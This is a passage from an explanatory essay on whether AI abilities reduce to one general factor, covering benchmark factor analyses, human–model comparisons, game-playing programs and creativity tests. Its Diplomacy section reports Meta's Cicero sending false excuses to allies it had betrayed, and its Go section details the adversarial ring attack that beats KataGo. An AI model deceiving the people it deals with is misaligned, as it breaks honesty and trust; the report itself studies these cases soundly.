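The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In Krakauer's interpretation, developers had all been building bigger models on more data, and then began to specialize.

The samples are too small for the 64% figure to be strong evidence. To check the results from mid-2024, Krakauer randomly shuffled the seven models' scores on each test 10,000 times, which removes any real relationship between the tests. In 5% of the shuffles, the first component had a share of about 64% or more. Chance would produce such a figure even more often with four models. The last row of the table is therefore compatible with a weaker general factor, an unchanged one or none at all. Krakauer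 accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

Scores on different tests also tend to correlate less among models of similar overall ability, whatever the underlying structure. In the example above, the correlation is 0.8 for all five people but −1 for Dee and Eve alone, because they have the same average and differ only in their profiles. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) describes this pattern in AI. One factor dominates when the sample runs from weak models to strong ones, but among the top half of models, scores behave as if they had roughly three to five dimensions. On a more varied set of 31 benchmarks, the figure for the top models was 5.7. Overall scores are therefore not enough for choosing between two leading models. This matters less for a comparison between humans and a far stronger machine, since the gap in general ability would be large.

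Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against one another beneath the general factor. After removing the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing the component produces most of this negative correlation mathematically. If the component weights *K* tests equally, each model's remaining scores must add up to zero, so a model above zero on some tests must be below zero on others. When the remaining scores vary by similar amounts across tests, their average correlation is −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. In the two-test example it is −1, even though nobody gave up vocabulary to learn arithmetic. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with difficult science questions, and school arithmetic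 with programming, which suggests that the abilities in each pair share something besides general ability.

Progress over time makes the general factor look stronger. Suppose one model from 2024 scores 20 in mathematics and 30 in coding, and another scores 30 and 20. Two models from 2026 score 70 and 80, and 80 and 70. Within each year the correlation is −1, because the model with the higher mathematics score has the lower coding score. Across all four models it is 0.92, but only because developers improved both skills between 2024 and 2026.

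Krakauer corrected for general progress over time by measuring how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date. The first component's share of the variance on the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairwise correlations stayed positive. General progress therefore inflates the factor but doesn't fully account for it. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations may be similarly inflated, because some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

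### What comparisons between models leave out

These correlations are calculated across models, so they don't show how models compare with people. If everyone in the example lost 30 points on vocabulary, its correlation with arithmetic would still be 0.8 and the first component would still account for 90% of the variance. Similarly, a weakness shared by every model could leave the general factor unchanged even if humans scored far higher on the affected test.

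The ADeLe Team, which developed an alternative method of testing AI, makes a related objection. Factor analysis explains differences between models, so it cannot detect an ability that nearly all of them have or nearly all of them lack. The team also considers it inconsistent to say both that models have only one to three abilities and that their abilities are uneven. But the two claims are compatible if, as the team points out, factor analysis explains only differences. If all models had the same uneven profile, with some scoring higher than others throughout, a single factor could explain every difference between them.

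An ability that all models lacked would matter most if it were part of creativity or foresight. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (March 2026) lists several candidates, including cognitive flexibility, monitoring one's own performance and producing novel explanations. AI results in mathematics since then cast doubt on whether the last is a general weakness. Still, none of the factor studies could have shown whether the list was right.

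These studies also tested a narrow range of abilities. The ADeLe Team thinks benchmark collections cover too few of the abilities that could be tested, and Epoch AI's analysis of Claudiness relied mostly on reasoning and mathematics. Hardly any of the benchmarks in these studies measure scientific creativity or strategic foresight. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) is unusual in using creativity to study uneven ability, and the section "What scientific creativity is and how well tests measure it" discusses creativity tests that control for general capability. The section "Strategic foresight as long-run decision making" describes a simulation in which newer models did worse. A general factor built from examinations and coding problems cannot establish how either ability will develop.

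ADeLe avoids some of these problems by choosing the abilities in advance. It defines 18, such as attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, and rates how much of each a question requires. A model's successes and failures then determine its level on each ability. The team used these profiles to predict which questions 15 models would get right on kinds of task left out of the fitting. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictions gave the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Because people chose the abilities, the number 18 is not a finding about machine minds, but the profiles contain information that a single score would lose.

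### Putting people on the same scale

Comparing models with people requires giving both the same tests. Haznitrama and colleagues tested 11 people and 10 models, most of them from 2025. In one task, the player searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes without reason. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so their difficulty was remembering. The models had the full record of their moves, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. Adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information.

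Across the tests and formats, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did relatively worse on the versions that people found hard. The other eight either showed no relationship to human difficulty or tended to do relatively better on those versions. Ten models and 11 people are too few for firm conclusions, but the results show how models can differ from one another mainly in overall strength and still have different strengths and weaknesses from humans.

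A single scale runs into trouble when people are added to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles easily but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't place people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions. An extension of the index from the end of August 2026 therefore rates each test-taker on four abilities, and includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts.

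| Ability | Leading models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human group |
| Long practical tasks on a computer | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on the leading models |

The four-ability version predicts scores left out of the fitting much better than the single scale does. It puts models ahead of humans in science, but that lead may not reflect research ability, because the tests reward recall across a whole field more than research. On one set of chemistry questions, specialists averaged 43%, while the best model scored 81%.

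The data are also sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks. The statisticians therefore had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the leading models were still behind average people on the puzzles. The exact positions are uncertain, but more than one dimension is still needed because the results on puzzles and science are opposite.

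### The argument from strange intelligence

If people and machines do not fit on one scale, does it follow that machines will never surpass people at everything? Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, come close to saying so. They build on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", AI systems that are far better than humans at some things and far worse at others. Schneider uses "hyperintelligence" for a category that includes both savant systems and superintelligences, and thinks it a mistake to assume that AI must pass through a humanlike stage on the way to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop this into a broader argument, which runs roughly as follows:

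1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments.
2. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and a system can be good with some and bad with others. Intelligence therefore has many dimensions.
3. No list of these dimensions, and no way of weighting them, is privileged. For any formula that gives a system one score, there is another about as plausible that gives a very different score.
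4. AI systems differ from people in their architecture, their environments and the origin of their goals.
5. AI is therefore likely to remain a "strange intelligence", with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike ours, and people will probably keep some advantages.

The second step is hard to deny, and the results on puzzles and science support it. But the factor studies count against one way of strengthening it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a single score loses a great deal of information when abilities correlate weakly, whereas language models' abilities correlate strongly on the benchmarks tried so far.

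The third step is also plausible, but it does not count against the uniformity claim. If a machine is ahead of people on every dimension, it is ahead under every weighting, so there is no need to choose one. Similarly, a box measuring 50 × 40 × 30 centimetres is bigger than one measuring 45 × 35 × 20, whether size means volume, height or the longest side. The lack of a privileged weighting matters only when the machine is behind on some dimension. Some weightings will then favour people, as in the earlier example of the four tests, and whether the machine is "more intelligent" overall will have no objective answer.

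The only remaining support for the conclusion is that machines differ from humans, but machines could have a different profile of abilities without being worse at any of them. The extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index projects that, if recent rates of progress continue, models will outperform committees of experts on long practical tasks by mid-2027 and the best human performers on abstract puzzles by mid-2028. Models would then be ahead of humans in science, long practical tasks and abstract puzzles, though their lead would be far larger in science than in puzzles.

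Chilson and Schwitzgebel could answer that three abilities are far too few. Their examples include grasping objects, understanding speech and responding to emotional cues, and they note that no finite system could achieve every goal in every environment. That limit applies to people as much as to machines, as Leike and Hutter's proof showed. On a limited list of things people care about, the case for a lasting human advantage rests on examples of machines making errors that seem alien to people. For instance, image-recognition programs can mistake one object for another after a change to the picture that no human would notice. Optical illusions fool people too, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly say that neither kind of error disproves general intelligence.

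But such errors today might not survive a large increase in ability. A superintelligence that knew about a weakness could train itself on the problem or write a separate program to deal with it. The errors it failed to notice would be the most likely to last, so a lack of self-monitoring, which *Cognitive Dark Matter* lists among the missing abilities, may matter more than any single gap in skill.

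## Systems that surpass humans at one task and fail at another

Game-playing programs have the longest record of superhuman performance. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, since nobody built Deep Blue to be general. The more troubling case is KataGo, a superhuman Go program that lost at Go in 2022.

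### How chess and Go programs became superhuman

Deep Blue relied on search. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies and its own replies to those, scored the position at the end of each line, and picked the move that left it best off against the opponent's best play. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and its engineers wrote the scoring formula with the help of chess masters.

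Go resisted this method for almost two more decades. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining 35^4, or about 1.5 million, positions. Go offers about 250 moves, and 250^4 is about 3.9 billion. Nobody knew how to write a good scoring formula for Go either. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to pick out promising moves and score positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games:

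1. A network takes in a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search follows the most promising lines, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules determine the winner.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the network towards the moves the search chose and the results that followed.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

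AlphaGo Zero played about 29 million games against itself in 40 days. A person who played ten games a day would need almost 8,000 years to play that many. Self-play works because Go has a definite winner and exact rules that let a computer simulate any game perfectly, so practice requires only computing time.

AlphaGo also produced new ideas. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from people who watched such systems at work. In it, David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, recalls that its 37th move in the second game against Lee broke a rule that players learn as children, and that some thought the operator had made a mistake. He also says that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for its own, which professionals now study.

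None of this helped either program with anything else. AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a 19-by-19 board and outputs places to put a stone, so it cannot represent a chess knight. DeepMind later applied the same procedure to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but had to train a separate network from scratch for each. Skill at one game did not transfer to the others, and people still had to supply the rules.

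### The defeat of KataGo

Even skilled opponents may not find a weakness in a player that beats everyone. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals, although each evening its developers gave them a log of every hand it had held. Noam Brown, who helped build Libratus, told an interviewer that this information is "golden" because poker players normally see only about a third of the hands that reach the end.

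In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any professional. The attacker trained by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned KataGo's mistakes but very little about good Go. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs easily beat the attacker but lose to KataGo, which makes a cycle like those that Gordienko and colleagues found in AI benchmarks.

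In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a group that forms a ring around some of the attacker's own stones, and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo's network keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker could still win even when KataGo used up to ten million search steps per move. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help.

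KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training data, but Wang and colleagues found that the defended version was still vulnerable. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the developers added positions from two newer attackers in February 2024. Researchers then trained one of the old attackers a little more, and it beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits per move, using a larger, oblong ring. The weakness remained, though the lower win rate suggests that the defence made attacks harder. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network, but newly trained attackers beat both. Since then, nobody seems to have published a Go program that withstands a new attacker.

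This counts against even the modest version of the uniformity claim, which says that a superintelligence may err but people have no advantage they know how to use. KataGo was strongly superhuman at Go by any ordinary measure, but a person who had studied one trick could beat it reliably. Its developers knew what was wrong and could generate as many examples as they liked, but more than a year of work did not fix it.

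### Invention and broken trust in Diplomacy

Unlike Go, the board game Diplomacy involves alliances. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their orders all at once, and they do not have to keep their promises. In a variant called Gunboat, players cannot talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from the moves. In 2022 Meta introduced two AI systems, Diplodocus for Gunboat and Cicero for the full game.

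*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament in which two versions of Diplodocus played with people. The better version came first, averaging a score of 27% over 50 games. An even split among the seven players in a game would give each 14%. The top-ranked human averaged 25% over 13 games. The margins of error were 4 and 6 points, so Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus beats the best humans. Three experts who reviewed the games all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program. Cicero's record is weaker. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once. These results do not fully support Dharna and colleagues' description of both systems as superhuman.

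The style of play is better evidence than the rankings. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus opened as Germany by building fleets, although Germany is traditionally an army power and fleets can't defend its border with France. Most French players left it alone because they didn't see a fleet-based Germany as a threat. As England, it once abandoned its whole homeland, which left it unable to build new units, then retook it and finished in a very strong position. In another game, it made several tactically useless moves in support of Zijlstra's units, and it attacked him after he took them as an offer of friendship and lowered his guard.

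Cicero's inventions were less admirable because they included false excuses. Its developers designed it to write only messages that matched its plans, and a filter removed any message that would hurt its position. When Cicero planned to betray an ally, the filter removed every honest message, so it sent nothing. In the next round it would often apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time, presumably because people in its training data often wrote that after a silence. Zijlstra says the excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't use it twice on the same player. An ally who noticed the pattern could have treated silence as a warning.

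These are one expert's memories of striking games, which are not typical. They do fit an explanation from Dharna and colleagues that reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the highest reward on average, while experienced people keep a margin of safety. Suppose a bold opening scores 40% in half of games and 10% in the rest, averaging 25%, while a cautious one always scores 22%. The bold opening has the better average but does badly in half of games. Zijlstra suspects that copying Diplodocus would improve his own average, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. So part of what looks like poor judgement in these programs comes from aiming for the highest average score, which is reasonable in a tournament of 50 games but less so for a decision that a government makes once.

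### Uneven profiles in the general models of 2026

General models still seem to be lopsided in this way. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 30, has a guessing rate of 10/40, or 25%.

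Models with similar overall scores differ enormously on this measure, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

| Model | Overall index, November 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |

Based on the published scores, Opus 5.5 gets about 65 of every 100 questions right and 17 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 58 right and 5 wrong. Opus gives more right answers, but each answer it gives is less likely to be right. Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The company gives no human scores, so these rates only allow comparisons between models, not with people.

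Gaps within a single model can be just as wide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the model 33.2% on a test of reasoning about long professional documents, the highest score of any model. The score is low partly because an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion. With about 13 criteria per document, a model that met each one independently 92% of the time would score about 33%. The score is still poor for anyone who needs the whole answer to be right.

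New versions also don't always improve at every task. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the overall index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, because it left out key facts more often.

### A test built to be easy for people

The ARC Prize organisation builds tests that ordinary people can pass and AI models cannot. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the rules, the goal and a plan. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. From 160 replays, it concluded that the models often worked out what a single action did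 but drew the wrong conclusions from it about how the game worked, or stuck with a wrong idea.

Half a year after ARC-AGI-3 launched, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledged that it had been wrong. It had also made the baseline easier since the launch, changing it from the second-best human to more typical play, but that can't explain a rise from under 1% to almost 100%.

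The score depended heavily on memory. Astra's best result was 62.7% with a standard set-up, in which it kept only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% with one that preserved its internal reasoning from one move to the next. The second set-up seems fairer, because people don't forget their thoughts after each move either. People are still cheaper, though. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while a person cost roughly $13 per game attempted. At that rate, $19,000 would pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts, and the test has far fewer games than that.

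### Whether the gaps are permanent

One common view is that these gaps are lasting and result from a different architecture, as the argument from strange intelligence suggests. Another is that they are temporary and will close as systems gain broader abilities. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said that either general AI is possible and will eventually solve the test, as ordinary people can, or AI is an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task.

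Confident statements about what AI could not do have mostly proved wrong. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of it, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected its hardest problems to resist AI for several years at least. Less than two years later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a tier added after Tao spoke. Robotics may be the next example. On a benchmark that uses a simulated two-arm robot, Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 27.6% to 64.9% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model, as one would expect if broader ability closes gaps without targeted training.

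Progress on guessing has been uneven. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that Google's model was the most accurate of the 40 tested but guessed 88% of the time. A year later, two Google models were at 4% and 11%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The rate then rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October, but GPT-6 Astra scored 51% before the change and 50% after it, so the new questions probably explain little of the rise. Similarly, thezvi had thought models no longer had trouble working out what the user wants, until the problem returned with GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither reading predicts that a closed gap will reopen. Google's low rates show that a language model need not guess half the time, so the cause is more likely how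 each developer trains its models.

The record of closed gaps is also less impressive than it looks, because people build benchmarks around known weaknesses and developers then work on those benchmarks. For years, no test covered KataGo's blind spot. The claim that AI always fails at something people find easy rests on selected evidence too. ARC Prize retires each test once models pass it and designs a harder one, so there will usually be a test that models fail.

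Much of the dispute goes away once limits of one kind of system are distinguished from limits of AI as a whole. Language models that answer without first working through the problem still did badly on the first ARC test in March 2026, more than six years after it came out. Developers overcame this weakness by having models reason at length before answering, so it lasted only in one kind of system. A superintelligence could be any kind of system, so a limit of today's models bears directly on the uniformity claim only if there is a reason every possible design would share it. KataGo's weakness survived a change of network, but it isn't a good candidate for such a limit, because the programs that shared it had all learned mainly from games against themselves, in which the ring attack rarely comes up.

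### From narrow systems to a general one

KataGo is far better than every human at Go and still has a weakness that humans can exploit, but this doesn't prove that a general superintelligence would have one. KataGo's network stays fixed during a match, so it keeps losing to the same trick. It can't read a paper about its own defeat or write a small program that counts the empty points around a ring of stones. A general system could do both, so it would probably learn to counter the trick after one loss.

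But losing once may be enough when the stakes are high, and strategic foresight is largely about decisions that can be made only once. The attacker also needed a huge number of practice games against an unchanging copy of KataGo. People might not have such access to a superintelligence, but another AI system might. People could then learn from that system what it found, as Wang's co-author learned from the attacker.

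Knowing about a weakness also doesn't guarantee that a system can fix it. The training data of today's language models almost certainly include a lot of writing about AI systems that make up answers, and any of these models can explain why it is better to admit ignorance. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

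## What scientific creativity is and how well tests measure it

Unlike a test of factual knowledge, a test of scientific creativity can't have an answer key, because nobody yet knows the right answer to a question that calls for a new idea. Testers instead judge whether an idea is both new and valuable. A random string of letters doesn't qualify because it has no value, nor does the multiplication table, because it isn't new.

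The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden pointed out that an idea can be new to whoever has it or new to history. The corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered were new to the program but old to Go players. Boden also described three ways of being creative:

- Combining familiar ideas. Darwin joined Malthus's argument that populations outgrow their food supply to what breeders knew about selecting animals.
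- Exploring what a set of rules allows. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot.
- Changing the rules. Copernicus moved the Sun to the centre of the planets' orbits, and Einstein dropped the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

The discovery of Neptune involved four tasks. Astronomers found a problem when Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, judged that the idea deserved months of calculation, and did the calculations. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet to explain why Mercury strayed too, and astronomers searched for "Vulcan" for decades. It doesn't exist, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. The two proposals looked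 much alike before they were tested, so a rating of an untested idea may be a poor guide to its value.

### Tests that use single words

The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores them as

DAT = 100 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(*wᵢ*, *wⱼ*))

where *n* is the number of words scored (usually the first seven valid ones) and the sum covers every ordered pair of different words. The term cos(*wᵢ*, *wⱼ*) is the similarity of two words, calculated from the company they keep in a large body of text. It is close to 1 for words with similar uses and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Three words with similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have an average distance of 0.8 and score 80.

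Each item on the Remote Associates Test has one right answer. The test-taker sees three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and has to find a single word that goes with all of them, in this case "cheese".

Even for people, the evidence that such tests measure creativity is modest. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) trace the evidence for the Divergent Association Task through two correlations. Its scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a shoe. Alternative Uses scores correlate at only about 0.17 to 0.22 with self-reported creative achievements, so they account for at most 5% of the variation in those achievements.

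A very simple program can also outscore people and language models on the Divergent Association Task. It picks a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then keeps adding whichever noun is least similar, on average, to those it already has. It averages 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. The human figure is based on one table of word similarities and the other two are averages over three tables, so the exact gap between the program and people is uncertain. Nobody would call the program creative, so a machine's higher score on this test is poor evidence that it is more creative than people.

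### One good answer or many different ones

Schapiro and colleagues gave these two tests and two related ones to 55 language models and checked whether the scores predicted four kinds of creative achievement: creative writing, output diversity, combining unrelated concepts, and scientific ideas. Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ when someone asks it the same open question repeatedly.

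Strong models do well on most tests, so a creativity test might predict good writing only because it tracks the general factor. To control for this, Schapiro and colleagues predicted each model's score on each benchmark from its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked whether the creativity test predicted how far each model scored above or below that prediction.

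| Test and achievement | Correlation on each benchmark | After controlling for general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association, creative writing | 0.49, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.39, 0.53, 0.68 |
| Remote Associates, creative writing | 0.62, 0.44, 0.51 | 0.15, 0.08, 0.28 |
| Divergent Association, output diversity | 0.30, 0.06 | −0.01, 0.08 |
| Remote Associates, output diversity | −0.24, −0.02 | −0.12, −0.01 |

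The Remote Associates Test mostly tracks general capability, since its correlations with writing are no longer statistically significant after controlling for MMLU-Pro scores. The Divergent Association Task still helps predict writing scores after this control, although language models judged the writing in two of the three benchmarks. The control also removes most of the variation in the third benchmark, which is based on users' votes. MMLU-Pro scores correlate with it at 0.87, so even a test that predicted it perfectly would correlate at only √(1 − 0.87²), or 0.49, with what remains.

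None of the four tests significantly predicted output diversity. GPT-5.4 had the highest Divergent Association score of all 55 models, but at the standard setting it used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Each list is excellent on its own, but the repetition makes the full set much less impressive. Schapiro and colleagues call this pattern "jagged creativity".

For scientific ideas, no test correlated significantly after the control, but only 20 to 22 models had the necessary scores. Schapiro and colleagues caution that a sample that small could reveal only correlations of about 0.56 or more, so a weaker link may exist.

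### Why stronger models repeat themselves

More capable models tend to give less varied answers. On Hivemind, a benchmark that measures how much a model's answers to real users' questions differ, diversity correlates at −0.59 with MMLU-Pro scores. On NoveltyBench, which gives credit for answers that are both different and good, the correlation is −0.32. The second correlation is weak evidence, because with 24 models, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in eight.

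Output diversity is a plausible measure of creativity, and it seems to fall as models become more capable, which is why it matters to the uniformity claim. But greater intelligence may not be the cause. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. The average Divergent Association score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of distinct words across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. The size of the drop varied widely. One small Llama model went from 341 distinct words to 13, and a larger one only from 331 to 236. Leading models have had a lot of this training, so it could explain much of the negative correlation between capability and diversity.

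Reasoning models give another reason to doubt that greater ability narrows a system's ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 26 models for hypotheses based on recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The reasoning models' hypotheses covered a wider range than those of the other models. But every model was less likely than the human scientists to propose that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Bao and colleagues suspect that models learned this from journals, which rarely publish such results.

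Diversity within one model is different from diversity between models. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance between answers from different developers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 open questions from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The direction of the trend is solid, since it appeared in all 1,000 random selections of models that Patel and colleagues tried, but its meaning is less clear. They compared whole lists of uses, so models that had merely settled on a similar format or length would also look more alike.

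### Whether scientific ideas follow general ability

Naming unrelated nouns has little in common with scientific work. The task in LiveIdeaBench, which Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*, is somewhat closer. A model gets one of 1,180 keywords from 22 scientific fields and must propose a research idea in at most 100 words. A changing panel of other language models scores the ideas for originality, feasibility and clarity, and for how much the ideas for the same keyword differ. A fifth score reflects how well a model does on its weaker keywords.

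Across 41 models, the scores correlated at only 0.36 with a test of general ability, about half the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found between ordinary tests. QwQ-32B-preview ranked eighth for ideas but fourth from last for general ability, while o3-mini-high was strong in general ability but mediocre at ideas. If the ability to generate scientific ideas is this separate from general ability, a system's general ability could improve greatly while its creativity improves much less. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.62.

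The judges are a bigger problem than the sample. Each model produced nearly 7,000 ideas, so random scoring errors should average out, but a bias shared by the judges would not. Ruan and colleagues compared the judges with human experts in only one field, partial differential equations, and found encouraging agreement. Bao and colleagues had much more human data, with 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. They prompted three AI judges to rate ideas as the scientists had, and no judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. LiveIdeaBench may therefore partly measure which ideas language models rate highly.

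### Blinded comparisons with experts

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had human experts blindly compare AI research ideas with other experts' ideas. The AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the difference was not significant.

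Such ratings don't show whether an idea will hold up when tested. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher spent about 100 hours and could change details of the experiments but not the method. Reviewers then rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

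| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas ended up behind, but with only 43 ideas, that final difference could easily be chance. The safest conclusion is that the AI ideas' initial lead disappeared when the ideas were carried out. This finding applies to one field and to a model from 2024, which is very old by the standards of late 2026.

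Newer trials have mostly gone back to judging ideas on paper. In the most recent, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eleven reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 machine-learning papers published in 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower on presentation, 11 lower overall and 20 lower on expected success. The comparison favours the papers, because published papers have already been selected from a longer list of ideas, and their authors had usually seen the results before writing them up. The blinding was also imperfect, since reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers. *IdeaTaste* also tested none of the strongest models. The best of its six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, beat the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but not on expected success.

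*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which physicists tested only planning. People supplied the ideas for eight projects, and human and AI reviewers judged four anonymized plans for each, one by a human and three by AI. The human reviewers preferred the human plan in five projects. The AI reviewers scored the AI plans about a point higher, which is another reason for caution about AI judges.

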